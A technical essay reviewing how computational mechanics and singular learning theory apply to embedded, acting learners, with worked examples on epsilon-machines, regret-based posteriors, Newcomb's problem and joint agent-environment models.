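These networks are like the outside observer of the standard theory, because the experimenters choose the process and a network's outputs during training don't affect the symbols that follow (transformers trained on interacting agents are a different case). The results also show why a predictor smaller than its world has to approximate. Mess3 has only three hidden states, but it has infinitely many causal states and infinite statistical complexity, so no finite memory can track it exactly. Riechers suggests measuring how similar the predictions from different pasts are, so that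 a limited predictor can treat pasts with similar predictions as the same.

### Observers inside the system

Crutchfield had asked about observers inside the system decades earlier, in *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), where he wanted to explain how anything new can appear in nature and for whom it is new. In a chaotic system, for example, each state determines the next, so the system's unpredictability is new only to an observer whose forecasts fail. The same is true of many patterns that scientists have found in fluids and chemical reactions. Chemists once denied that there were patterns in the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a chemical mixture oscillates, and the reaction's behavior did not change when they accepted them.

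He calls this pattern formation. An outside observer starts with a set of possible patterns and looks for them in the data, like a receiver who already has the codebook for a message. Anything outside that set looks like noise to the observer.

In intrinsic emergence, by contrast, the system itself uses the patterns that appear. Crutchfield's example is a financial market, where traders' collective behaviour produces prices and the traders use the information in those prices to decide what to buy and sell. The prices matter to the traders whether or not an economist is watching. Describing this requires putting the observer in the system, as Crutchfield does: "The observer in this view is a subprocess of the entire system."

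He pictures a universe of agents, in which each agent's environment consists of all the others. An agent's senses give it a partial view of the environment's state. It builds a model from a series of such views, within the limits of its memory and other resources, and then acts through "effectors" that change the environment. The model need not be an explicit representation, so a designer looking at an agent might have to infer its model from how the agent's responses match its surroundings.

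This agent is much like Emmy, the embedded agent of Demski and Garrabrant. It is smaller than its world, its world consists of things like itself, and its actions change what it will later have to predict. But its sensors and effectors are fixed, and Crutchfield doesn't discuss an agent that reasons about its own design.

Crutchfield's formal work in *The Calculi of Emergence* concerns an observer who reads a series of measurements of some other system. He defines statistical complexity and gives procedures for building an epsilon-machine from data and for moving to a new class of models when the old one fails. He applies these tools to chaotic systems, hidden Markov models (random processes with hidden states) and cellular automata. This programme does not include effectors, and he discusses its implications for evolving populations of agents at the end. His essay *Is Anything Ever New?*,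 from the same year, is a synopsis that he says leaves out the technical details to clarify the motivation.

The procedure for changing model classes is relevant to embedded agency because it concerns what an observer should do when its hypotheses are inadequate. Crutchfield's simplest example has two hidden states, A and B, and like the golden mean process it never produces two 0s in a row. From A, the process always produces a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either produces a 1 and stays or produces a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability.

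An observer who sees a 0 knows that the process is in A. After that, each 1 makes B more likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability of B after $n$ 1s as $n/(n+1)$, so the probability that the next symbol is a 0 is

$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)}, \quad\text{that is, } 0,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac38,\ \dots$$

Every value of $n$ gives a different forecast, so this two-state source has infinitely many causal states. If an observer could only use finite lists of states, its model would keep growing as it examined longer pasts and would never be complete. A different kind of model, a single state with a counter that records the number of 1s since the last 0, describes the process exactly. Crutchfield calls this change in the kind of model innovation.

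The process has infinitely many causal states, but its statistical complexity is only about 2.7 bits because long runs of 1s are rare. An observer with little memory could stop counting 1s at ten and predict almost as well.

In singular learning theory, the family of models stays fixed while the posterior moves within it. Crutchfield's observer can leave the family, which makes it more like an embedded agent whose hypotheses don't include the truth. But the source of the measurements stays the same while the observer changes models, just as it does while Watanabe's learner updates its posterior.

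### The cognitive agent of 2025

Crutchfield and Alexandra Jurgens returned to agents in *Agentic Information Theory*. They define a cognitive agent as one that observes a stationary environment and interprets each observation using an internal model, ideally the environment's epsilon-machine. In doing so, the agent produces time series of its own, such as its uncertainty or causal state at each moment. Crutchfield and Jurgens call these information processes and ask whether the processes behave well enough for the agent to use them in later estimates and decisions.

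Crutchfield and Jurgens's main results concern stationarity and ergodicity. Suppose each of the agent's readings depends only on a fixed, finite window of symbols. If the environment is stationary, so is the series of readings, because each reading comes from applying the same rule to symbols whose statistics don't change. If the environment is also ergodic, so are the readings. The paper applies these results to the agent's causal states, its prediction uncertainty and several other measures of information.

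The proof for causal states treats the current state as a function of a finite window. This is true of the golden mean process, where the window is one symbol, but not of the Even Process, where the current state may depend on a run of 1s of any length. The conclusion still holds, because a standard theorem extends it to states that depend on the whole past.

All this assumes that the agent has synchronized with the environment, meaning that it knows the current causal state. Until then, its readings go through a transitional phase in which their statistics change. This phase lasts one symbol for the golden mean process and until the first 0 for the Even Process.

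Crutchfield and Jurgens also define what an observation means to an agent. The surprise of a symbol is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Its degree of meaning is the same quantity for the causal state to which the symbol leads, using the long-run weight of that state. The golden mean process shows how the two come apart:

| Current state | Symbol | Surprise (bits) | Next state | Degree of meaning (bits) |
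|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 1 | Free | 0.585 |
| Free | 0 | 1 | Forced | 1.585 |
| Forced | 1 | 0 | Free | 0.585 |
| Forced | 0 | infinite | Reset to the start | 0 |

In the forced state, a 1 is no surprise, but the agent still learns from it that it is back in the free state. A 0 would contradict the model, so the agent would return to its initial ignorance, and the observation would have no meaning for it. The average degree of meaning equals the statistical complexity, here 0.918 bits, and Crutchfield and Jurgens prove this in general. "Meaning" here measures only how rarely the agent visits a state and doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

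They treat wrong internal models through worked examples, not theorems. In one, an agent uses the golden mean machine to interpret a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. The model rules out only two 0s in a row, which never occur in this sequence, so nothing contradicts it. But after every 1, the agent assigns equal probability to 0 and 1. Its average surprise is therefore half a bit per symbol, although the sequence is perfectly predictable. Because the model is fixed, the agent never learns that 0 always follows 1.

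In the other example, the agent applies the same machine to the Even Process, which often produces two 0s in a row. The agent then meets symbols that its model forbids, and it resets each time. A wrong model can therefore fail visibly or give a stable misreading, so stable readings are no evidence that the model is right.

Crutchfield and Jurgens describe the agent as building its epsilon-machine, but they set aside how it does so and assume that it already has a model. They also assume that the agent "takes no actions on the environment", and they say in their conclusion that they have addressed only half of the problem of agents that observe and act. The agent comes closest to affecting its environment when it "prepares the environment appropriately" before an experimental run, but none of their equations represents that preparation. The effectors of Crutchfield's 1994 agents have no counterpart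 in the 2025 theory. Crutchfield and Jurgens leave relaxing these assumptions to sequels, in which they expect epsilon-transducers to have a central role.

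## What happens to singular learning theory when the learner produces its own data?

In reinforcement learning, a learner chooses actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Its data record the results of its actions, so they depend on how it behaves. Elliott and colleagues extended singular learning theory to this case. In their equations, the parameter $w$ appears in both the distribution of the data and the learner's model.

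### Trajectories and regret

The learner's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each observation. A parameter $w$, such as the weights of a neural network, fixes the policy $\pi_w$. An episode begins in a random state $s_0$. The learner receives an observation $o_0$ and takes an action $a_1$, the environment moves to a new state $s_1$, and this repeats for up to $T$ steps. The whole record is a trajectory $\tau$, and its probability is

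$$q_w(\tau) = \Lambda(s_0)\,p(o_0|s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_w(a_t|o_{t-1})\,p(s_t|s_{t-1},a_t)\,p(o_t|s_t).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the distribution of the starting state, and the factors written $p$ describe the environment. Trajectories replace Watanabe's samples, and $q_w$ the fixed source $q$.

Regret takes the place of loss. The regret of policy $w$ is $G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$, where $R(w)$ is the policy's average return (total reward) and $R_{\max}$ is the highest average return of any policy in the family. The regret of a single trajectory $\tau$ with return $r(\tau)$ is $g(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - r(\tau)$, where $V^*(s_0)$ is the best average return from the trajectory's starting state $s_0$.

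The baseline depends on the start because some starts allow higher returns than others. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching cheese in one step, and 2 per cent less for each further step. From 20 steps away, the best possible return is 0.68. With a single baseline for every start, a mouse that began beside the cheese would have negative regret.

### Scoring one policy with another policy's data

The data set is a list of pairs, $D_n = \{(w_i, \tau_i)\}$, where policy $w_i$ produced trajectory $\tau_i$. The policies can vary, and in practice they are usually earlier versions of the learner.

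The learner must use these trajectories to judge policies that did not produce them. Elliott and colleagues do this with importance sampling, a standard method of reweighting data. Suppose that the old policy turned left 20 per cent of the time, and a candidate would turn left 60 per cent of the time. Each trajectory that went left then counts three times, and each one that went right counts half. In general, trajectory $\tau_i$ gets the weight $\rho_i(w) = q_w(\tau_i)/q_{w_i}(\tau_i)$, and the estimated regret of $w$ is the weighted average

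$$G_n(w) = \frac{\rho_1(w)\,g(\tau_1) + \dots + \rho_n(w)\,g(\tau_n)}{n}.$$

The learner doesn't know the laws of the environment, so it might seem unable to calculate $q_w(\tau_i)$. But the same environment factors appear in the numerator and the denominator, and they cancel:

$$\rho_i(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_w(a_t|o_{t-1})}{\pi_{w_i}(a_t|o_{t-1})}.$$

Only the learner's own action probabilities remain in the weights. The weighting adds noise because the weights for individual actions multiply. If a candidate policy doubles the probability of each of 20 actions in a trajectory, that trajectory gets a weight of more than a million.

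Elliott and colleagues then need a rule for turning regret into belief. Ordinary Bayesian learning gets its likelihood from the model, but a policy is not a prediction about the world. They adopt a principle from control theory, that probability is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, and define a generalized posterior

$$p(w|D_n) \propto \varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta G_n(w)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The constant matters because regret has units. Measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars would make every trajectory count as a hundred times more evidence, unless $\beta$ fell by the same factor. The learning coefficient does not have this problem, because it is an exponent and the units change only the factor in front.

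### The theorem and its conditions

The main condition, Assumption 4.1 in the paper, is that no trajectory the learner could produce has a higher return than the best average return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy, because a policy could then produce any given trajectory every time.

A gamble breaks the condition. Suppose one action always returns 1, and another, the gamble, returns 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is optimal, with an average return of 1.5, but a trajectory that returns 3 has a regret of −1.5.

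Without windfalls, no trajectory has negative regret. An optimal policy has an average regret of zero, so every trajectory it produces must have a regret of exactly zero, and there is no noise at the optimum. Close to the optimum, the weighted regret of each trajectory lies between zero and some bound $B$, so the average of its square is at most $B\,G(w)$. This is the relatively finite variance that Watanabe needed, and here it follows from the absence of windfalls.

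A policy can also be a local minimum of the regret without being the best overall, which matters for the intermediate stages of learning. Assumption 4.2 imposes the variance condition directly at such points. It requires that, for $w$ near the local minimum $w_0$, the average squared difference between the weighted regrets of the policies at $w$ and $w_0$ is at most a constant times $G(w) - G(w_0)$. This must be checked separately for each local minimum.

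Given these assumptions, Theorem 4.3 states that Watanabe's free energy formula holds in a small region around $w_0$, with regret in place of loss. The free energy is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + n\beta G_n(w_0)$, plus a remainder that does not grow with $n$. The shape of the regret near $w_0$ determines $\lambda$ and $m$. Until enough data arrive, a simple policy can therefore have lower free energy than a more complex one with lower regret. Lau and colleagues' method of estimating $\lambda$ also carries over.

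Elliott and colleagues say that environments with windfalls will require new techniques. These include most games of chance and most settings in which other people act unpredictably.

### A mouse in a grid

The theory predicts that training moves in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Elliott and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in a 13 by 13 grid whose outer ring is wall. The mouse moves up, down, left or right and earns its reward when it reaches the cheese. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the researchers could calculate the regret of any policy exactly.

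They trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with REINFORCE, which runs the current policy and then makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. Each update used 9,600 simulated episodes running in parallel, and a full training run took about 8,000 updates. In the main experiment, the cheese was placed in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their estimated local learning coefficients across 25 networks with different random seeds.

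| Phase | What the mouse does | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 ± 5.7 |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese when it is on the way | 126 ± 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

The regret stayed nearly level within each phase and fell sharply between phases, and the coefficient rose as the regret fell. A mouse whose training ended in phase 2b went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was more often in a random place and later rewards counted for more, some networks went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

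The coefficient does not seem to be just the regret in another form. In the 23 runs that showed all three phases, it changed by a different amount per unit of regret in each transition. A statistical test gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a difference that large if the relation were linear. The coefficient also drifted down late in phase 3, when the mouse's behaviour had almost stopped changing.

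This supports the predicted direction of change, but the experiment doesn't test the timing, because the theorem concerns a Bayesian posterior and these networks learned by gradient descent. The grid was also an easy case for the theory's assumptions, since moves are deterministic and the mouse affects the grid only by moving.

### When earlier data choose later policies

The theorem's proof treats the policies $w_1, w_2, \dots$ as a sequence given in advance, and each trajectory as an independent draw from its own policy. Elliott and colleagues replace the central limit theorem Watanabe uses with Lyapounov's version, which allows independent samples from different distributions.

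In real training, though, each policy depends on the trajectories before it. Elliott and colleagues describe the learning algorithm as the natural source of the sequence of policies. Suppose a learner begins by turning left or right with equal probability, and left is correct. If its first turn is right, the update raises the probability of left to 80 per cent, and if its first turn is left, nothing changes. So if the second policy is 80 per cent left, the first turn must have been right. Given the sequence of policies, the first trajectory is not a random draw from the first policy, so the proof doesn't cover this learner.

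The theory looks repairable when the learner produces its own data. When the learner acts, its current policy is fixed, and the next weighted regret has the correct average whatever happened before. The errors therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and central limit theorems exist for such sequences. Someone would still have to show that the errors converge for all parameters at once, which is the harder part of Watanabe's argument.

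The proof also requires the sequence $w_i$ to converge to a policy that is not optimal, which matters for a learner that improves. The importance weight divides by the probability that the old policy gave to a trajectory, and an optimal policy often gives some trajectories zero probability. As the data-gathering policy approaches such a policy, the weights on those trajectories grow without limit.

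These problems with the law of large samples would arise even if the environment did not respond to the learner. A different problem arises when it responds to the policy itself.

### What has to cancel

The environment's factors cancel only if they are the same for every $w$. The learner in Elliott and colleagues' extension of singular learning theory affects the next state through its actions, and the rule that turns actions into states never changes. AIXI relates to its environment in the same way, so the extension covers a learner that acts, but not one that its environment can inspect or predict.

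Suppose instead that the environment responds to the policy as well as to the actions, so that its factor is $q_{\text{env},w}(\tau)$. The correct weight is then

$$\frac{q_{\text{env},w}(\tau_i)}{q_{\text{env},w_i}(\tau_i)}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_w(a_t|o_{t-1})}{\pi_{w_i}(a_t|o_{t-1})},$$

and the learner cannot calculate the ratio on the left without knowing how the environment responds. Write $R(w, w')$ for the average return of policy $w$ in an environment that has responded to policy $w'$. The true return is $R(w, w)$. An estimate that leaves out the environment's ratio gives $R(w, w_i)$ on average, which is the return $w$ would earn if everyone still expected $w_i$. The two agree when $w = w_i$, and they can differ greatly elsewhere.

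### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between two principles. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but agents who take only the opaque box usually leave with more money.

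Let $w$ be the probability that the learner takes only the opaque box, and suppose that the predictor knows $w$ and fills the box with probability $w$. The opaque box is then worth $1{,}000{,}000w$ on average, and the learner also gets the 1,000 dollars with probability $1-w$:

$$R(w,w) = 1{,}000{,}000\,w + 1{,}000\,(1-w).$$

This rises with $w$, so the best policy is always to take one box.

Now suppose the learner has gathered its data with policy $w_i$. In those data, the box was full with probability $w_i$, whichever action the learner took. Reweighting the actions doesn't change how often the box was full, so the weighted estimate averages

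$$R(w,w_i) = 1{,}000{,}000\,w_i + 1{,}000\,(1-w),$$

which falls as $w$ rises. For data from a learner that took one box 90 per cent of the time, the figures in dollars are:

| Candidate's chance of taking one box | True return | Average weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 901,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,500 | 900,500 |
| 0.9 | 900,100 | 900,100 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

The estimate is correct only for the policy that gathered the data, and it ranks the rest in the wrong order. More data from the same policy don't help, because they only make the learner more certain of $R(w,w_i)$. If the learner switches to the policy that looks best and gathers new data, it finds the opaque box empty and earns 1,000 dollars, but the weighted estimate still favours taking both boxes.

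This false ordering would become clear only after many trials, because a million-dollar prize makes the data noisy. For data gathered at $w_i = 0.5$, the average pull towards taking both boxes exceeds one standard deviation of the noise only after about two million trials. Before that, the posterior mostly depends on which action happened to coincide with full boxes more often.

The problem also violates the assumption about windfalls. A learner that takes both boxes when the opaque one is full gets 1,001,000 dollars, which is more than the optimal average. But this is separate from the bias, which arises because the environment responds to the probabilities behind an action and not just to the action. Suppose instead that the predictor foresees the agent's actual action, not its policy, and is right 99 per cent of the time. One box then pays 990,000 dollars on average and both pay 11,000,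 whatever policy gathered the data. The 1,001,000 payoff still occurs, so the theorem still doesn't apply, but the weighted estimate is correct on average.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe such problems as worlds with several "approximately you-shaped pieces". Here, the predictor's knowledge of $w$ is one of those pieces. The importance weight accounts for $w$ only through the learner's action probabilities, so it leaves out the copy in the predictor.

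### The shape of the true regret

The true regret in Newcomb's problem is $999{,}000(1-w)$. Its learning coefficient is 1, because the policies with regret below $\varepsilon$ occupy an interval next to $w = 1$ whose length is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Elliott and colleagues also define an annealed posterior, which uses the true regret $G(w)$ instead of its estimate. In Newcomb's problem, this posterior concentrates on taking one box, which has zero regret.

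The geometry also depends on how the environment responds to the learner. Suppose the predictor watches three practice rounds and fills the box if the learner takes one box in at least two of them. The box is then full with probability $3w^2 - 2w^3$. Near $w = 1$, the box is rarely empty, so the learner does best by taking both boxes about once in 6,000 rounds, which earns about 8 cents more per round than always taking one box. The optimum is now slightly inside the interval, and regret curves upward on both sides of it, so the learning coefficient is 1/2. The learner's model and prior are the same as before, and only the predictor's method has changed.

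The theory also needs the regret to be an analytic function of $w$, and a predictor can prevent that. If the predictor fills the box exactly when $w$ is above 1/2, the return jumps at $w = 1/2$. The learner can get as close as it likes to 1,000,500 dollars by lowering $w$ towards 1/2, but no policy attains that figure, so the regret has no minimum around which to measure a coefficient.

An experimenter can estimate the true regret by running each candidate policy and averaging its returns, since the estimate is correct when $w = w_i$. Elliott and colleagues do something close to this when they estimate learning coefficients. Their sampler moves through the parameter space in small steps and gathers new trajectories from the current policy at each one. But it takes the direction of each step from the gradient of the weighted regret, which leaves out how the environment responds to a change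 in policy. In Newcomb's problem, the sampler would record correct regrets but follow a gradient towards taking both boxes.

The bias can also distort the geometry without moving the optimum. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the agent's policy, goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. Suppose the agent stays in Damascus with probability $w$, Death goes there with the same probability, and survival is worth 10. The true return is $20w(1-w)$, which is highest at $w = 1/2$, so the regret is $20(w - 1/2)^2$ and the learning coefficient is 1/2. But in data gathered at $w_i = 1/2$, both cities are equally safe, so the weighted estimate averages 5 for every $w$. For a learner that has found the best policy, the estimated landscape is therefore flat, with a learning coefficient of 0.

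### Learners in Newcomb-like environments

The same failure appears in learners that use no importance weights. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy as well as on the action. Its practical example is a fleet of cautious self-driving cars. If each car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which, careful driving would probably do better. Once a fleet is known to be careful, other drivers cut in front of it, and the cars lose time and some of the safety that careful driving gives.

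Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the return from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 when full and the transparent box is worth 5. A learner that nearly always takes only the opaque box finds it nearly always full, so it earns about 15 instead of 10 on the rare occasions when it tries both, and it switches. As it takes both boxes more often, the opaque box is empty more often. The learner ends up earning 5, and going back to only the opaque box would now earn it nothing.

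They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the limit must be ratifiable, a term from decision theory meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, so a learner that keeps exploring can't converge to the best policy, which is to take one box. A learner that stops exploring might keep taking one box, because it would never find out that taking both pays more.

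A policy $w'$ is ratifiable in a one-step problem when $w = w'$ maximises $R(w, w')$ over $w$. The importance-weighted learner stays where it is under the same condition. Both methods fail because they compare actions while holding the environment's response fixed. In the study of retraining, similar fixed points are called stable.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the learner's policy, but the learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge. Softmax learners choose actions with higher estimates more often, but not always. In simulations of a version of the problem with unequal payoffs, they reliably found the best mixture if their choices became less random slowly enough. But Bell and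 colleagues construct a three-action problem in which softmax learners move away from the only ratifiable policy.

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, for further work. The earlier formula gives the average direction of REINFORCE in Newcomb's problem with the million-dollar box. The average update uses the slope of $R(w, w_i)$ at $w = w_i$, which is −1,000 for every $w$. The true slope is +999,000, because raising $w$ also makes the box full more often, which adds 1,000,000. REINFORCE leaves out this effect, so on average it moves towards taking both boxes.

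Later work on performative reinforcement learning, in which the deployed policy changes the environment, is partly an attempt to recover the missing term. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) proves that, under assumptions about how the environment responds, repeated retraining with a suitable penalty converges to a stable policy. A stable policy need not be the best one, as Newcomb's problem shows. The goal in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is an algorithm that finds the best policy. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the policy gradient theorem for environments that respond to the policy and builds a learning algorithm on it.

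Another option, which Bell and colleagues mention, is to learn the return as a function of the whole policy instead of assigning values to single actions. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would estimate $R(w,w)$ directly. Singular learning theory needs the geometry of this function, but the learner has to try many policies, and the environment has to respond to each of them, before the learner can estimate the function's shape.

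Some environments respond to more than the current policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces environments that contain a copy of the agent's learning algorithm. One of them trains its copy on the same history with every reward set to zero, to work out what the real agent would have done in that case. Two agents with the same parameters could then receive different rewards, because their different learning algorithms would have reacted differently to a history without rewards. The regret is no longer a function of $w$, so it has no landscape in parameter space for a learning coefficient to describe.

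## What does computational mechanics model when the predictor acts?

Elliott and colleagues could extend singular learning theory to a learner that acts because they assumed that the environment turns actions into results by a fixed rule. Computational mechanics describes such a rule exactly with the epsilon-transducer, which Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield developed in *Computational Mechanics of Input–Output Processes* (2015). The epsilon-transducer describes a channel, meaning anything that turns inputs into outputs, in the way that the epsilon-machine describes a process.

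### One transducer for every forecaster

A channel assigns a probability law over output sequences to each input sequence. A history $h$ is now a record of past inputs and outputs. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs, whatever the future inputs turn out to be:

$$h \sim h' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \Pr(\overrightarrow{Y}\mid\overrightarrow{X},h) = \Pr(\overrightarrow{Y}\mid\overrightarrow{X},h').$$

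The epsilon-transducer consists of these causal states and, for each state and input, the probability of each output and the state that follows.

Modeling the process as a transducer solves a problem that came up with the golden mean process. When a forecaster announced a prediction for each symbol and the process tended to produce the opposite, each style of forecasting led to a different epsilon-machine. With the announcement as input and the symbol as output, one transducer with the same two states, free and forced, covers every forecaster. Forecasters differ only in the inputs they supply, and the transducer doesn't specify how those are chosen.

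*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) covers only channels that are stationary and causal. A stationary channel follows the same law at all times. In a causal channel, no output depends on a later input.

In a feedback loop, the recorded data can appear to violate causality even though every agent in the loop obeys it. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents. Agent T ignores its inputs and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent U copies each of T's outputs, and the copy becomes T's next input. Any sequence of three outputs from T therefore has probability 1/8. But given T's first three inputs, the probability of its first three outputs is 1/2, because the second and third inputs are copies of the first and second outputs. Someone who knew only the record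 might conclude that T foresees its inputs.

The remedy is to condition each output only on what came before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives T's channel, and multiplying T's channel by U's gives the probability distribution of the whole record. Conditioning on the full record gives the same channel only when no output affects later inputs.

Stationarity is a more serious restriction for a learner. A network trained from random weights will behave differently in its first week and its tenth, so the process it forms with its environment has no fixed statistics until learning stops. The agents that Baltieri and colleagues study update their memories, but the update rule stays the same.

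### Three models of one exchange

Baltieri and colleagues apply the construction to an agent and an environment that exchange actions and observations, and define three models on the same histories.

| Model | What it predicts | When two histories share a causal state |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Observations, for any future actions | They give the same forecasts under every sequence of actions |
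| Agent | Actions, for any future observations | They give the same forecasts under every sequence of observations |
| Joint | The actions and observations that will actually occur | They give the same forecasts of the whole exchange |

The environment and agent models are epsilon-transducers. The joint model describes actions and observations together, so it has no inputs. It is therefore an ordinary epsilon-machine whose symbols are action-observation pairs.

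Baltieri and colleagues write that embedded agency inspired the joint model, and they cite Demski and Garrabrant for the idea of agents that model themselves as part of their world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes predicting actions and observations together, using universal induction. The joint model is immediately useful for interpreting trained AI systems. A researcher who finds something like a belief state in a network's activations has to ask whether it is a state of the environment, of the agent's own policy or of the exchange between them, because a state that is enough to predict one of these may not be enough to predict another.

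### A single bit with infinitely many states

Their worked example shows how different the three models can be. The environment contains one hidden bit, which the agent can either reset or hold. A reset replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and a hold leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, taken here to be 0.1.

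After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9. If the agent then holds and reads another 1, the probability rises to 0.988, and another hold and reading of 1 raise it to 0.9986. Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 9, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. If the probability that the bit is 1 is $p$, the next hold will give a reading of 1 with probability $0.1 + 0.8p$, so different beliefs give different forecasts. The environment model has to cover every sequence of actions, including runs of holds of any length, so it has infinitely many causal states even though the environment has only one bit.

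The agent is a controller with three memory modes. In the reset mode, it resets the bit and moves to the first-hold mode. In the first-hold mode, it holds, then moves to the second-hold mode if the reading is 1 or back to the reset mode if the reading is 0. In the second-hold mode, it holds once more and returns to the reset mode. Each mode gives a different pattern of future action, so the agent model has three causal states.

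When the controller runs in this environment, it never holds more than twice in a row. Only five situations differ in what they imply about the future:

| Controller's mode | Readings since the last reset | Probability that the bit is 1 | Next action | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | any | makes no difference | reset | 0.5 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.9 | hold | 0.82 |
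| First hold | 0 | 0.1 | hold | 0.18 |
| Second hold | 1, 1 | 0.988 | hold | 0.89 |
| Second hold | 0, 1 | 0.5 | hold | 0.5 |

Once the controller is about to reset the bit, what it has learned about the bit no longer matters, so the first row needs no belief. The joint model therefore has five causal states.

Baltieri and colleagues show that if pairs of environment and agent states contain enough information to predict the exchange, the number of states in the joint model is at most the number of environment states times the number of agent states. Here that product is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the number of joint states.

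### Keeping only the actions that occur

Restricting the environment model to actions the agent might take gives a more useful relation. Baltieri and colleagues call the result a support-restricted model. An action is supported after a given history if it has a probability above zero in the coupled system. For supported actions, the model gives the usual forecast of the next observation. For any other action, it outputs a failure symbol and permanently enters a state in which it always outputs that symbol.

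In the example, the controller is deterministic, so only one action has nonzero probability at each point. The five joint states lead to five different environment states, and the failure state makes six. The corresponding agent model has four states (the three modes and a failure state) because noisy readings allow the environment to produce any sequence of observations.

Baltieri and colleagues prove three theorems about the general case:

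- Theorem 16: two histories that share a joint causal state also share a support-restricted environment state. The environment model therefore has at most one more state than the joint model, the extra one being the failure state.
- Theorem 17: the joint model fixes the transitions. If joint state $s$ gives probability $p(a,o|s)$ to action $a$ followed by observation $o$, and $q(a|s)$ to action $a$ overall, the environment model gives $o$ the probability $p(a,o|s)/q(a|s)$ after $a$. The next state is the one that corresponds to the next joint state.
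- Theorem 18: together with the failure state, these facts determine the whole support-restricted environment model from the joint model.

The proof of Theorem 16 goes one step at a time. If two histories lead to the same forecasts of the whole exchange, then the same actions are possible after both, and each action leads to the same forecast of the next observation. Whichever action and observation come next, the extended histories again share a joint state, so the argument repeats. The same results hold for the agent model with actions and observations swapped.

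The map from joint states to environment states can send several joint states to the same environment state. Suppose an agent turns left 70 per cent of the time on even days and 30 per cent of the time on odd days, and the chance that a given turn succeeds is the same every day. The joint model needs separate states for even and odd days, but the environment model doesn't, because the day affects only what the agent does.

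### Questions about actions that never occur

A model of the realized exchange can't forecast what would happen if the controller held ten times in a row. The joint model assigns this event probability zero, and the support-restricted model outputs the failure symbol at the first hold the controller would not have made. The unrestricted environment model can forecast this, and it needs its infinitely many states to make all such forecasts.

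An agent needs these answers to choose between policies. In Demski and Garrabrant's example of the five- and ten-dollar bills, an agent goes wrong because it never tests its false belief about the ten, which it doesn't take. The failure symbol is at least better than a false forecast, since it marks the question as one the data can't settle. Elliott and colleagues' reweighting also can't score actions that the old policy never took.

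The finite count also depends on some probabilities being exactly zero. If the controller took the wrong action one time in a hundred, runs of holds of any length could occur, and both the joint model and the support-restricted environment model would have infinitely many states. Most of these states would be so rare that a small approximate model would forecast almost as well, but the exact theory still distinguishes sharply between a controller that never errs and one that rarely does.

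When the environment responds to the policy itself, an environment model can be wrong even about actions the learner sometimes takes, as the reweighted estimates were in Newcomb's problem. If a learner sometimes takes one box and sometimes both, its joint model is right about that learner, but the environment model that Theorem 17 derives from it is wrong about a learner with any other policy. No failure symbol appears, because both actions occur. Each policy has a correct joint model, but no single environment model is correct for every policy.

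### Any process can be a conversation

Ehrlich and colleagues start from two agents in a loop, each a transducer whose outputs are the other's inputs, and ask which processes such loops can produce. Their Theorem 1, which they call feedback universality, is that such loops can produce every joint process of two sequences.

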